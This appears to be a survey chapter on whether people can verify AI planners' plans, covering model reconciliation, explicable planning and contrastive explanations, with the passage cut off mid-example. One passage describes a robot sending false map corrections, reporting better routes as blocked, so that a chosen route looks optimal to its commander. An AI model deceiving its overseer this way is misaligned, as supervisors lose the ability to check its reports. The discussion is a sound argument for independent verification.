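### Whether minds are limited to tractable problems

Some cognitive scientists use complexity theory to judge which theories of the mind are plausible. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) examines the idea that human cognitive abilities must be computationally tractable because brains are finite and have limited resources. On this view, it is implausible that people can find the shortest plan for every task they meet, because Bylander proved that problem PSPACE-complete.

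Researchers disagree about what counts as tractable. The strictest view, the P-cognition thesis, limits cognition to problems solvable in polynomial time, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lists several researchers who have advocated it. Van Rooij contrasts it with a version that allows any fixed-parameter tractable problem, as long as the parameter stays small in everyday life.

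Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that heuristics don't explain how people could solve intractable problems. A fast method that sometimes misses the optimum does not compute the optimum, so if people use one, a theory that says they optimise describes the wrong ability. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the theory until it describes something tractable that people could actually be doing.

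Another objection is that complexity classes describe the worst case. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman*, suggest that only a small portion of the instances of intractable problems are really hard, and that good heuristics exploit the structure of typical instances. They had 28 people work on 28 tour puzzles, told them how long their tours were, and found that the tours were close to optimal.

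Near-optimal tours don't contradict the tractability thesis. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell proved in the 1990s that, for points on a flat surface, polynomial-time methods can guarantee tours as close to optimal as we like. It would be evidence against the thesis if people reliably found exact optima as puzzles grew, but the knapsack participants missed the optimum in most attempts even with 12 items or fewer.

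Their failures don't support the thesis either. Twelve items have only 4,096 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly, and NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with puzzle size. Limited memory seems a better explanation. Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that a standard table-based method would need about 109 bits for one of their 10-item puzzles, many times what people can hold in working memory. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers mentally can be just as hard, even though multiplication has a polynomial-time method.

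Franco and colleagues' results give more support to the objection that worst-case complexity doesn't determine how hard a particular instance is. All three of their puzzles are NP-complete, and the number of cities, variables or items stayed fixed, yet people's accuracy depended heavily on the instance. A supervisor won't necessarily face mostly easy instances, though. Checking whether a plan is optimal means asking whether any plan can beat a limit set right next to the optimum, which is where people make the most mistakes.

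The fixed-parameter version of the thesis can explain why size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. With twenty points, five of them inside the boundary, only about 1.4 million of the 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours keep the boundary points in order. The results on inner points fit this explanation, but puzzles with fewer inner points also looked more like circles, which may have made them easier. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several other cases where the fixed-parameter version succeeds and the polynomial-time version fails. It also describes a case in social reasoning where people's difficulty doesn't follow computational complexity at all.

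### From puzzles to plans

These puzzles are in the same complexity class as planning when the plan must be written out in full. Deciding whether a plan exists within a length bound given in unary is NP-complete, and so are the yes-or-no versions of the three puzzles. The puzzles are easier than planning in other respects. Any order of the points is a valid tour, and any set of items within the weight limit is a valid knapsack, but changing one early action in a plan can make a later one impossible, and some planning tasks have no plan at all.

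It also helps that people can see a tour. Van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues compared 7-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults in *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?* (2006). They concluded that perception alone can produce very good tours, although adults seem to improve on them by reasoning. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues still call the role of forward planning unclear in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson* (2026). Ormerod and Chronicle mention a 1974 experiment with 4 to 10 points, in which people found better tours from a drawing than from a table of distances. A robot's list of actions is more like the table. People may therefore also do well with a delivery route on a map, but there is less reason to expect this with a plan for stacking blocks or managing fuel.

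*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) uses a puzzle that is closer to planning. People trace a path through a grid to collect every gem without passing through the same place twice. Always going to the nearest gem can lead to a dead end, and people must look between one and eight gems ahead, depending on the puzzle. Any path that collects all the gems is a solution, so the puzzle tests whether people can find a valid plan, not whether they can find or recognise the shortest one.

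Research on games gives a rough idea of how far ahead people search. Four-in-a-row, played on a 4 × 9 board, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025). *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) includes a model of experienced players of this game. With settings estimated from earlier data on human play, the model expands 636 positions per move and looks about five moves ahead. These numbers come from fitting a model to people's moves, and playing against an opponent differs from classical planning. Still, a search of this size would be far too small to rule out the 5,592,405 shorter sequences in the earlier example of a 12-action plan.

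## A search-and-rescue robot that corrects the person's map

Participants in the puzzle experiments all had the right information, but a robot's supervisor may not. If the supervisor thinks a blocked corridor is open, an optimal plan that avoids it looks like a detour, and careful checking will only confirm the supervisor's mistaken belief that the plan is too long. Researchers use the term "human model" for the planning task as the person believes it to be.

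*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model. The robot's plan is optimal in the robot's model but looks inefficient or impossible in the person's, so the robot sends corrections until the plan is optimal in both. Earlier explanation programs justified a plan using only the robot's model, which Chakraborti and colleagues compare to a soliloquy.

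A correction can change any part of the task, such as a fact in the initial state, a goal, or an action's cost, preconditions or effects. Suppose the parcel robot has only one hand and the supervisor doesn't know this. The robot has to send four details: its hand is free at the start, a pickup requires a free hand, a pickup fills the hand, and a drop frees it. If the robot leaves out either detail about pickups, the 6-action plan still looks possible to the supervisor. If it leaves out the detail about the start or the one about drops, its own 10-action plan looks impossible.

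### Three ways to correct a map

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, describe a robot in a damaged building and a commander who follows it from outside. Both started with the same map, but the robot has since found changes. It has to get from point P1 to point P17, and the commander's map is wrong in three places:

- The corridor from P2 to P3 is clear, but the map shows it blocked by fire.
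- The corridor from P16 to P17 is blocked, but the map shows it clear.
- The door at P8 is unlocked, but the map shows it locked.

The robot's optimal route takes eight moves and uses the corridor from P2 to P3. The commander expects it to head for P7 and arrive through P16. On the commander's map, the robot's route is impossible and a good alternative is available.

The full correction contains every difference between the two models. It always works, because it makes the human model identical to the robot's, but it can be very long.

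A correction limited to the plan contains only the differences that concern actions in the plan. On a map, these are differences in the corridors and doors along the robot's route. A program can compute this correction easily, but it may not be enough to show the person that the plan is optimal. That also depends on the alternatives, and the person may be wrong about those as well.

The minimal complete correction is the smallest set of true details that makes the plan optimal in the human model. Several sets may tie for smallest.

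| Correction | Details the robot sends | How its route then looks to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Full | P2 to P3 is clear, P16 to P17 is blocked, the door at P8 is unlocked | Optimal |
| Limited to the plan | P2 to P3 is clear | Possible, but worse than the route through P16 |
| Minimal complete | P2 to P3 is clear, P16 to P17 is blocked | Optimal |

How much the minimal correction can leave out depends on the task. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) created faulty human models by deleting preconditions and effects from standard planning domains. In four Rovers tasks with ten deleted details each, restoring one or two was enough, while the correction limited to the plan restored nine or ten. In four Logistics tasks with five deleted details each, the minimal correction had to restore four or all five.

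### Corrections that don't last

A minimal correction can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may tip over. Its tuck action does both. To deliver a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. The person doesn't know that moving has these requirements, or that tucking lowers the torso, so they expect Fetch to just pick up the block, move and put it down.

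The minimal complete correction tells the person only that moving requires a tucked arm. Suppose the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. Their model still doesn't show that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the robot's plan now seems to lack an action.

The robot could instead have sent two other details, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. The plan would then be optimal in the human model and would stay optimal if the person later learned about the arm. Sreedharan and colleagues call a correction monotonic if no further true detail can undo it. As the example shows, the smallest monotonic correction doesn't have to contain the minimal complete one.

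Here "true" means only that a detail agrees with the robot's model, which may itself be wrong. If the robot's sensors mistake thick smoke for rubble, the robot will remove a usable corridor from the commander's map. Its detour will then look optimal to the commander, whose original map could have exposed the error. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, also warn that the same techniques can support lies. A robot that may send false details could make almost any route look optimal by reporting every better one as blocked. The commander therefore needs an independent way to check the corrections, such as a camera image of the rubble.

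### Doing what the person expects

The robot can also leave the human model alone and change its plan. In explicable planning, the robot looks for a plan close to the one the person expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, express the aim as minimising

cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan,

where α sets how much the person's expectations count. They give the example of a robot asked to darken a room. If it can't move around easily, breaking the light bulbs may cost it the least, but people would much rather have it close the blinds or switch off the lights.

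The robot can't directly observe the plan a person expects, so Zhang and colleagues train a program on labels that people give to plans. A person watches a plan one action at a time and labels each action with the task it seems to serve. For a rover, the labels are collecting, storing and observing. In their example, the rover turns back towards the place it just left, and the person leaves that move unlabelled because it seems pointless. The plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that have a label. The program learns to predict the labels, so it can score plans that nobody has seen.

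A plan can get a perfect score and still be longer than necessary. When the two-handed robot carries the parcels one at a time, a person could label all ten actions as delivering one parcel or the other, so the plan would score 1 even though it is four actions too long.

In the damaged building, the robot can't follow the route the commander expects because the last corridor is blocked. Both maps allow a route between P5 and P6 once the robot clears some rubble there. The robot could take this route without sending any corrections, but it is not optimal on either map, and the commander may still wonder why the robot doesn't go through P16.

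A robot can combine the two approaches by assigning a penalty to each correction. In the example from Sreedharan and colleagues' 2019 paper, most actions cost 10, going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. The table compares the two plans the planner chose under different penalties.

| Route | Cost of the robot's actions | Corrections | Total at 1 per correction | Total at 100 per correction |
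|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through P2 and P3 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 280 |
| Through the door at P8 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

The route through the door needs only the correction that P16 to P17 is blocked, because the commander learns that the door is unlocked by watching the robot open it. The two routes have equal totals when each correction adds 20 to the total, and the robot takes the door when a correction adds more. In another version, the planner adds a penalty to a plan that looks suboptimal to the commander and weighs it against the rest of the total. The robot then takes the same route and sends no correction.

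The door plan is a balanced plan, which gives up some quality to reduce the explanation needed. With a penalty of 100 per correction, the commander's map still shows P2 to P3 as blocked, so the route with a cost of 100 looks optimal although one with a cost of 80 exists. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their 2021 article that people can't distinguish balanced plans from optimal ones. A commander who agrees that a plan is optimal may therefore have received too few corrections to see the better one.

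### The difficulty of finding a short correction

A program can compute the full correction by comparing the two descriptions, in time proportional to their length. To find a shorter correction, it has to consider which details to send and which better plans would remain.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, considered tasks in which every action costs 1. They asked whether a correction of exactly k details makes a given plan optimal in the human model. The question has the following structure:

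There is a correction of size k such that the plan works in the corrected model and no shorter sequence of actions does.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati proved that the correction problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in this class have a "there is" followed by a "for every", whereas NP problems have only the "there is" and coNP problems have only the "for every". Higher levels allow more alternations between the two, and all levels lie inside PSPACE.

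The proof that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ expresses it as a logical formula. One group of variables records which details the robot sends, another simulates the robot's plan, and a third describes a possible shorter plan. The formula requires that some choice of details makes the robot's plan work and leaves no shorter plan that reaches the goal.

The proof that the problem is hard turns a formula into a correction problem. A small example uses the formula "(x and y) or (x and not y)" and asks whether some value of x makes it true for every value of y. The answer is yes, because the formula is true whenever x is true.

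In the matching planning task, the robot has a five-action plan that goes around a gate. To go through the gate instead, it would choose a value for y, show that each half of the formula is false, and present a pass. That takes at most four actions, and the robot can't change y once it has started on the formula. In the human model, x is false and the robot has two passes. In the robot's model, x is true and it has no pass.

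The person thinks x is false, which makes both halves of the formula false, so they see a three-action plan and the robot's five actions look wasteful. If the robot tells the person only that x is true, one half of the formula is true whatever y is, so the robot can't get through the gate and the five-action plan is optimal. Telling the person that one pass is missing would not help, because they would think the robot still had the other. In general, choosing the correction corresponds to choosing x, and looking for a shorter plan to trying every y.

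Finding a short correction is harder than bounded plan existence with a unary bound and easier than plan existence in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati explain that the comparison with general planning isn't quite fair, because the robot's plan is part of the input and the program only has to rule out sequences shorter than that plan.

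Checking that a correction works means confirming that the plan is optimal in the corrected model, which is again the coNP-complete problem of optimality verification. The person who receives the correction faces this problem too, because even a correction that works is not itself a short proof that the plan is optimal.

The search program in the 2021 article starts from the human model, tries adding details, and computes an optimal plan for each corrected version it examines. For the slowest of four blocks-world tasks, the program took 18.5 seconds with three differences between the models, about ten minutes with seven, and almost two hours with ten. Ten differences allow only 1,024 possible corrections, so finding optimal plans takes up much of the time.

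Sreedharan and colleagues also tested a shortcut that doesn't compute optimal plans for each candidate. It stops when the robot's plan works in the corrected model, every action in that plan contributes something, and either the plan the person expected no longer works or the robot's plan rates better than before. This usually gave corrections of the same size as the exact method. In two Logistics tasks, however, it sent three details when the smallest complete correction had five. The robot's plan could not have been optimal in the person's model with only those three corrections, so a person who checked carefully would have found a better one.

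Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, write both models as logical formulas and look for the fewest statements that would let the person deduce the robot's conclusion. Their method was faster than the earlier search when corrections were long or the models differed a lot. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati object that the method doesn't always remove false beliefs. For example, if the person wrongly thinks an action leads straight to the goal, adding true statements may leave that belief in place.

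### Participants who explained routes

The group ran two experiments to find out whether people explain plans in this way. It first reported them in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), which has the same main title as the 2017 paper. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 article describes the experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, participants played the role of the robot. Each saw 12 pairs of maps, with a planned route on the correct map, and marked changes on a teammate's faulty map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal. Twelve participants received only this instruction, and another 10 were also asked to use as little information as possible.

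The first group mostly gave the full correction, although the researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so marking every difference took little effort. The second group mostly gave minimal complete corrections. Few participants in either group limited their corrections to the robot's route, which suggests that people see the need to deal with the alternatives too.

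The researchers had shown participants how to mark changes on a map, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted. More participants agreed that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many in the first group added written comments, and some participants compared the route's cost with that of particular alternatives. Such comparisons help the reader see which route has the lowest cost, which a corrected map leaves them to work out.

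### Participants who judged routes

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. They saw 12 maps, which they knew might be wrong, and the robot's route on each. They could call the route optimal or merely workable, ask for an explanation first, or pass. When the route was optimal on the robot's own map, a participant who asked received one of three corrections at random: a full one, a minimal complete one, or one limited to the plan. On some maps, participants could instead get an explicable or balanced plan. An explicable plan was already optimal on the participant's map, so its explanation was empty.

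A correct verdict earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each request for an explanation lost 5. Passing carried no penalty. To discourage guessing, the researchers also announced a penalty of 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible.

Sreedharan and colleagues report that participants were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". They plot the accuracy for each type of correction but don't state percentages. Participants who received full or minimal complete corrections generally recognised that the route was optimal. The correction limited to the plan left a better route open on four or five maps (the article gives both numbers). The correct answer for those maps was that the route worked but might not be optimal, and participants mostly gave that answer.

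The result for the limited corrections is the most informative. After a full or minimal complete correction, the right answer was always "optimal", so participants could have scored perfectly by trusting the robot. Trusting it would have led to a wrong answer on the maps where the limited correction left a better route open. The participants' success on those maps suggests that at least some of them compared routes on the corrected map.

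The accuracy figures cover only participants who asked for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues excluded the others because they might have been using a different map from the one on the screen. This makes sense for testing the theory, but it leaves out supervisors who accept or reject a plan without asking, and their accuracy matters too. The groups are also small. If about 60 percent of the 27 participants asked about a route, each type of correction would get only about five verdicts per map.

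The theory predicts that people will ask for an explanation exactly when the robot's plan is not optimal in the human model. The participants did so much less consistently:

| Route on the participant's own map | Predicted to ask | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | about a third of the time |
| Not optimal | all | about 60 percent of the time |

Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests partly to caution, which the scoring encouraged. A correct verdict scored 70 points more than a wrong one, and each request deducted only 5 points, so asking made sense for anyone who expected it to raise their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Someone who asked about all 12 maps and judged every route correctly would have scored 540, just enough for the largest bonus.

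Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest that people may not be optimal planners. In about 40 percent of the cases where a better route was visible on their own map, participants didn't ask, and caution can't easily explain this. Some probably didn't see the better route. The researchers looked for a trend, such as fewer requests as trust grew, and found none.

Most participants said their trust in the robot had increased. This is hard to interpret as a benefit because the robot never proposed an impossible route or sent a false correction, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed such errors.

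### Why maps are an easy case

A map shows nearly everything the robot can do, so finding the shortest route is far easier than planning in general. The map also allows a simple proof that a route is optimal. The robot could write a number beside each point, starting with 0 at the start, so that the numbers at the two ends of any usable corridor differ by no more than the corridor's length. If the goal's number is 80, every route to it has a length of at least 80, so a route of exactly that length is optimal. The commander could confirm the lower bound by checking each corridor once.

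The same numbering works for any planning task if it covers every state, but the ten-parcel task has more than three million states. For a task of that size, even a perfectly accurate corrected description may give the person no practical way to rule out a better plan.

In the 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this difficulty by explicitly assuming that the person has the same planning ability as the planner and can compute an optimal plan. The 2021 article suggests two ways to relax this assumption. The person might accept any plan whose cost is within a fixed margin of the optimum, or might compare the robot's plan with a limited number of good alternatives. Both are more realistic assumptions about people, but neither gives the person using the robot an argument that its plan is optimal.

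A person may be confused because their model is wrong, because working out the consequences is too hard, or both. The 2019 paper treats the need for help with reasoning as a separate problem from correcting the model. Sreedharan and colleagues propose supplementing corrections with a simplified version of the task, a refutation of the particular alternative the person has in mind, or an account of what each action makes possible. The parcel count would also help, because it shows a person who already has the right description why six actions are needed.

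### Unknown human models and later alternatives

The robot also has to know what the person believes. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues let it mark the details it is unsure about. Ten uncertain details allow 1,024 possible models of the person's beliefs. The robot can look for one correction that works for all of them, or ask questions first so it can leave out what the person already knows. In their tests, one search covering 16 possible models took about 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for searching each model separately.

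The same method can produce one explanation for several people. In another rescue example, the robot must meet a colleague inside the building and then continue to P5. The colleague and the commander have different maps and expect different meeting places. Three corrections make the robot's plan optimal on both maps, although the commander already knew one of them.

Later researchers mostly still assumed that the robot has a usable estimate of the human model. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends reconciliation to uncertain knowledge but still gives the robot an approximate version of that model.

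*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this assumption for robots that help people with everyday tasks, because users can't be expected to describe everything they believe. Instead, a language model predicts the mismatch from the user's question and the robot's data. If the user asks why the robot isn't fetching a cup, the mismatch may be that the robot's database has no cup in it. The explanation can then address that mismatch without showing that any plan is optimal.

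Others question whether the definition should require optimality. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as temperature or fuel. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. So a method that must confirm a plan is optimal before explaining it can't work for these systems in general.

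*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) moves further from the original idea. When one party hands over an unfinished task, the system estimates the task's current state from the user's report and recorded data, without trying to reconstruct what the recipient believes. A rescue robot's handover might list which corridors it has searched and which are blocked. The next operator would have an accurate starting point, but would still need a planner or a proof to know whether the remaining route was the shortest.

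## Answering the question "why not another plan?"

A supervisor who doubts a robot's plan often has an alternative in mind, such as a different first action or another order of deliveries. Researchers call this a foil, and they call an explanation that compares it with the robot's plan a contrastive explanation. The supervisor supplies the foil by asking the question, so the robot doesn't have to infer what the supervisor believes.

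Most questions about plans seem to have this form. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of three planning tasks: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, and in 151 of them they asked why the plan contained one thing rather than another. In 75 questions they asked why an action was in the plan at all, in 35 they named an action they had expected instead, and in 10 they asked about the order of two actions.

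### Questions as constraints

Krarup and colleagues turn the question into a constraint and add it to the planning task. A planner solves this restricted task, and the person compares the new plan with the original one. Every plan for the restricted task is also valid for the original task, so the costs of the two plans are comparable.

Suppose the supervisor of the two-parcel robot asks, "Why not deliver the first parcel before picking up the second?" The program adds "parcel 1 in C" to the preconditions for picking up parcel 2. The robot then has to take parcel 1 to C, walk back to A and walk to C again. The best plan under this constraint has 10 actions (six moves, two pickups and two drops), compared with 6 in the robot's plan. The table gives the answers to this and three other questions.

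| Question | Constraint | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why not deliver parcel 1 before picking up parcel 2? | Picking up parcel 2 requires parcel 1 in C | 10 actions |
| Why not walk to B first? | The plan starts with the move from A to B | 8 actions |
| Why not put parcel 1 down in B? | The plan contains that drop | 8 actions |
| Why pick up parcel 2 in A? | The robot can't use that action | No plan exists |

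Each answer covers a whole set of plans. The 10-action answer, for example, rules out a better plan only among those that deliver parcel 1 before picking up parcel 2. Even together, the four answers don't cover plans that start with a pickup, collect both parcels in A before delivering either, and put parcel 1 down only in C. The robot's 6-action plan is one of these, and the answers don't rule out a 5-action one. To prove that a plan is optimal, the answers would have to cover every plan that could be shorter.

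In this task, asking why each of the six actions is in the plan is enough to show that all six are necessary, as the earlier test that ignores deletions did. For the one-handed robot, that test found only six necessary actions, while asking about each action shows that all eight different actions in its 10-action plan are necessary. The resulting lower bound of eight is still two too low, because the robot has to move from A to B and from B to C twice each, and the questions only show that each move occurs at least once.

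Follow-up questions can help a person find a plan they prefer. Krarup and colleagues let people add one constraint after another. In a test with random questions, their planner could still solve 20 of 30 tasks after twelve rounds. But the twelfth answer covers only plans that satisfy all twelve constraints, so a supervisor can rule out more plans by asking the questions separately.

The new plan may also satisfy the literal constraint but not be what the person had in mind. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between shelves, and the original plan takes about 20 units of time. If someone asks why Jerry unloads pallet 1 before pallet 2 rather than after it, the planner returns a plan of 27.5 units in which Tom delivers pallet 1. This satisfies the constraint because Jerry never unloads pallet 1. If someone asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf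 4, the planner returns a plan of 23 units in which Tom sets up the shelf for no purpose. If a stricter constraint requires this action to contribute to a goal, the new plan takes 29 units, and Tom puts a pallet on shelf 4, picks it up again and carries on.

### Comparisons with a plan that isn't optimal

The comparison of 10 actions with 6 is sound because 10 is the minimum under the constraint. A planner that returns any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest, can give a misleading answer. Suppose the robot proposes to carry the parcels one at a time, in 10 actions, and the supervisor asks why it doesn't carry both at once. The planner might return a 12-action plan with six unnecessary moves between A and B. Since 12 is more than 10, the robot's plan looks justified, although the shortest plan that carries both at once has only 6 actions.

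To defend the robot's plan against a foil, the planner has to prove that no plan that meets the foil's constraint has a lower cost. A high enough lower bound on the cost of those plans proves this, so the planner doesn't always have to find the best one.

Krarup and colleagues tested their method on 840 restricted tasks, made from random questions about plans for 12 competition tasks. In 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, so a person asking the question would have learned nothing about the foil. On the harder tasks, many restricted plans were better than the original. The largest improvement shortened a plan from about 256 units of time to 171. Adding a constraint can never shorten the optimal plan, so this random question showed that the original plan was far from optimal.

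Planners for robot arms and bodies often have a time limit, so they may return only the best plan they have found so far. In Brandão, Canal and colleagues' *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), a robot has to reach a shelf, and its planner has ten seconds. A user asks why the robot doesn't pass the table on the left. The program runs the planner again until it finds a path close to the suggested one, then reports that the planner would have found this path if given 30 seconds. An explanation that lists only the advantages of the chosen path would leave out the effect of the time limit.

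### What the user studies measured

Krarup and colleagues tested their system with 20 volunteers in two groups of ten. Everyone received the warehouse plan, could ask questions, and saw the resulting plan beside the original. For one group, the system also highlighted the differences and the costs. That group asked an average of 5.1 questions, while the other asked 3.7. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without.

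Krarup and colleagues' statistical test seems to have counted every answer separately, although each person gave several, so it overstates how certain the difference is. Both groups received contrastive plans, so the study mainly shows that people like having the differences pointed out. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind the planner's choices.

*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) compared people who could ask contrastive questions with people who couldn't. The study used a program that schedules a home battery, a car charger and household appliances when electricity prices change hourly. The 128 participants judged schedules for the fictional residents Alice, who works days, and Bob, who works nights. The 63 people who could ask questions had to ask at least five about each schedule. The table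 gives average ratings out of 7, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Rating | Alice, with questions | Alice, without | Bob, with questions | Bob, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 5.72* | 5.34 | 5.63* | 5.02 |
| Helpfulness | 5.94* | 5.57 | 5.58 | 5.20 |
| Ease of understanding | 5.58 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.08 |

The planner took almost two minutes on average to answer a question, and it stopped without answering some. In the group that couldn't ask questions, a few participants thought that a cheaper schedule existed, but they were wrong because the recommended schedules were optimal. Since the study included no wasteful schedules, we can't tell from the ratings whether asking questions would have made people less satisfied with one.

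*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports higher trust and more confidence that the system was correct, and warns that poor or overlong explanations may reduce trust. More confidence is useful only if the system is correct, so the test in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* is more relevant. People judged whether an agent had made appropriate decisions, and explanations of the trade-offs between its objectives made their judgements significantly more accurate as well as more confident.

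All these systems depend on someone asking a useful question. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people without special training often struggled to think of any, so the system suggests some. The most useful question for testing whether a plan is optimal is one that leads to a better plan, but a person who could reliably find such questions would have little need for the planner.

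### Why the other plan costs more

From a difference of four actions, the supervisor can see that the foil is worse but not why. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for the reason by removing details from both tasks until the difference in plan cost is as small as possible.

In the parcel example, the program could remove the requirement that the robot be in A to pick up parcel 2. After delivering parcel 1, the robot could then pick up parcel 2 from C and drop it there, so the restricted plan would have 6 actions, the same as the optimal plan for the original task. With the requirement in place, the restricted plan is therefore longer only because the robot has to walk back to A for parcel 2 after delivering parcel 1.

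To see whether people give reasons of this kind, Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people to explain why a constraint made a plan longer or a task impossible (*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, 2026). Of their 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause instead of just describing how the plans differed. The researchers identified 265 reasons in them and tested each one by removing the corresponding detail from the task. This eliminated the constraint's effect for 159 reasons and reduced it for 58, while the other 48 reasons were irrelevant.

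Many of the irrelevant reasons came from a task about a satellite with two cameras. People often wrote that using a second camera took longer because the satellite had to switch it on and calibrate it. But the satellite could do both while doing something else, so they added no time. A plausible explanation of why one plan is worse than another can therefore be wrong, even when the person giving it has the complete task and both plans.

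### Map changes that would make another path optimal

Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, answer "why not this path?" with the smallest change to the map that would make the suggested path optimal. In their map of a university campus, easy ground has a weight of 1 per metre and hard ground, such as stairs, has a weight of 8.

Suppose a robot takes a level route of 60 metres, but its supervisor expected it to take a shorter one with 20 metres of level ground and 10 metres of stairs. Level ground costs 1 per metre and stairs cost 8, so the robot's route costs 60 and the expected route costs 100. If the stairs were easy ground, the expected route would cost only 30. The explanation is therefore that the stairs would have to be easy ground for the expected route to be better. The supervisor can check this by looking at the stairs. If they are really a ramp,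 the map is wrong and the robot should take the shorter route.

To find the change, the program first makes the expected path at least as good as the robot's path, changing the ground type in as few places as possible. Then it computes the best path on the changed map. If this is a new path, the program adds it to the list of paths that the expected path must match and tries again. For one question about the campus, it found a change of 14 map areas, covering two staircases, in half a second. A search adapted from model reconciliation took 49 minutes.

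Brandão and colleagues tested these explanations on 19 people with experience of planning algorithms. They guessed which of two paths was faster, then received the answer and an explanation, and did the same for five more pairs on the same map. Their median accuracy was 80 percent when the explanation gave map changes and 65 percent when it gave only the two travel times. Accuracy was also 65 percent when the program listed every equally small change, up to 27 for one question. Brandão and colleagues suspect that the long lists overwhelmed people.

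If the suggested path becomes optimal only after a change to the map, it isn't optimal now. As with the parcels, this doesn't show whether any other path is better than the robot's. The supervisor still needs the planner's search, or the numbering of points described earlier, to know that the robot's path is optimal.

In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) extend the idea to planning tasks in general. They look for the smallest change to a task that would allow a plan with a desired property, such as a truck visiting the coffee shop before the butcher's. They prove that finding such a change is often about as hard as finding a plan.

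### Pictures in which no paths cross

When several robots move at once, a supervisor may care more about collisions than about cost. A single drawing of all their paths is hard to judge because two paths can cross without a collision if the robots reach the crossing at different times. *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) splits the plan into periods in which no two paths share a point, and draws a separate picture for each. In one example, three robots move around a grid for 23 time steps, and the supervisor only has to check three pictures to see that no lines cross in any of them.

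A program can quickly find the fewest pictures that a given plan needs. It follows the robots and starts a new picture whenever a robot is about to enter a place that another has used in the current picture. Finding a plan that needs only a few pictures is harder, because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, as Almagor and Lahijanian prove.

A plan that is easy to check may take longer. If ten robots follow one another closely through a narrow corridor, their paths overlap and the supervisor needs many pictures. If each robot waits until the one before it has left, about ten pictures are enough, but the last robot arrives much later. In one of Almagor and Lahijanian's tests with four robots, the shortest plan took 20 steps and needed two pictures, while a plan that needed only one picture took 31 steps.

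A supervisor can see from the pictures that the plan is valid, but not that it is optimal. The 31-step plan, for example, has the simplest possible picture but takes 55 percent longer than necessary. Almagor and Lahijanian based their method on research about how quickly people notice crossing lines, but did not test it with supervisors. They also point out that if every true claim had an explanation that was easy to find and check, and no false claim had one, the original problem would have been easy.

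### A second planner as challenger

A second planner can look for a better plan, so the supervisor doesn't have to think of foils. If the robot proposes to carry the parcels one at a time and the second planner returns the 6-action plan, the supervisor can show that the robot's plan isn't optimal by simulating the six steps, even if nobody trusts the second planner.

Simulating extremely long plans is impractical, but two programs that disagree can help the supervisor find the error. For example, after 1,048,576 steps, a 21-bit binary counter should have a 1 only in its highest bit. Suppose the robot reports a different final state and a challenger objects.

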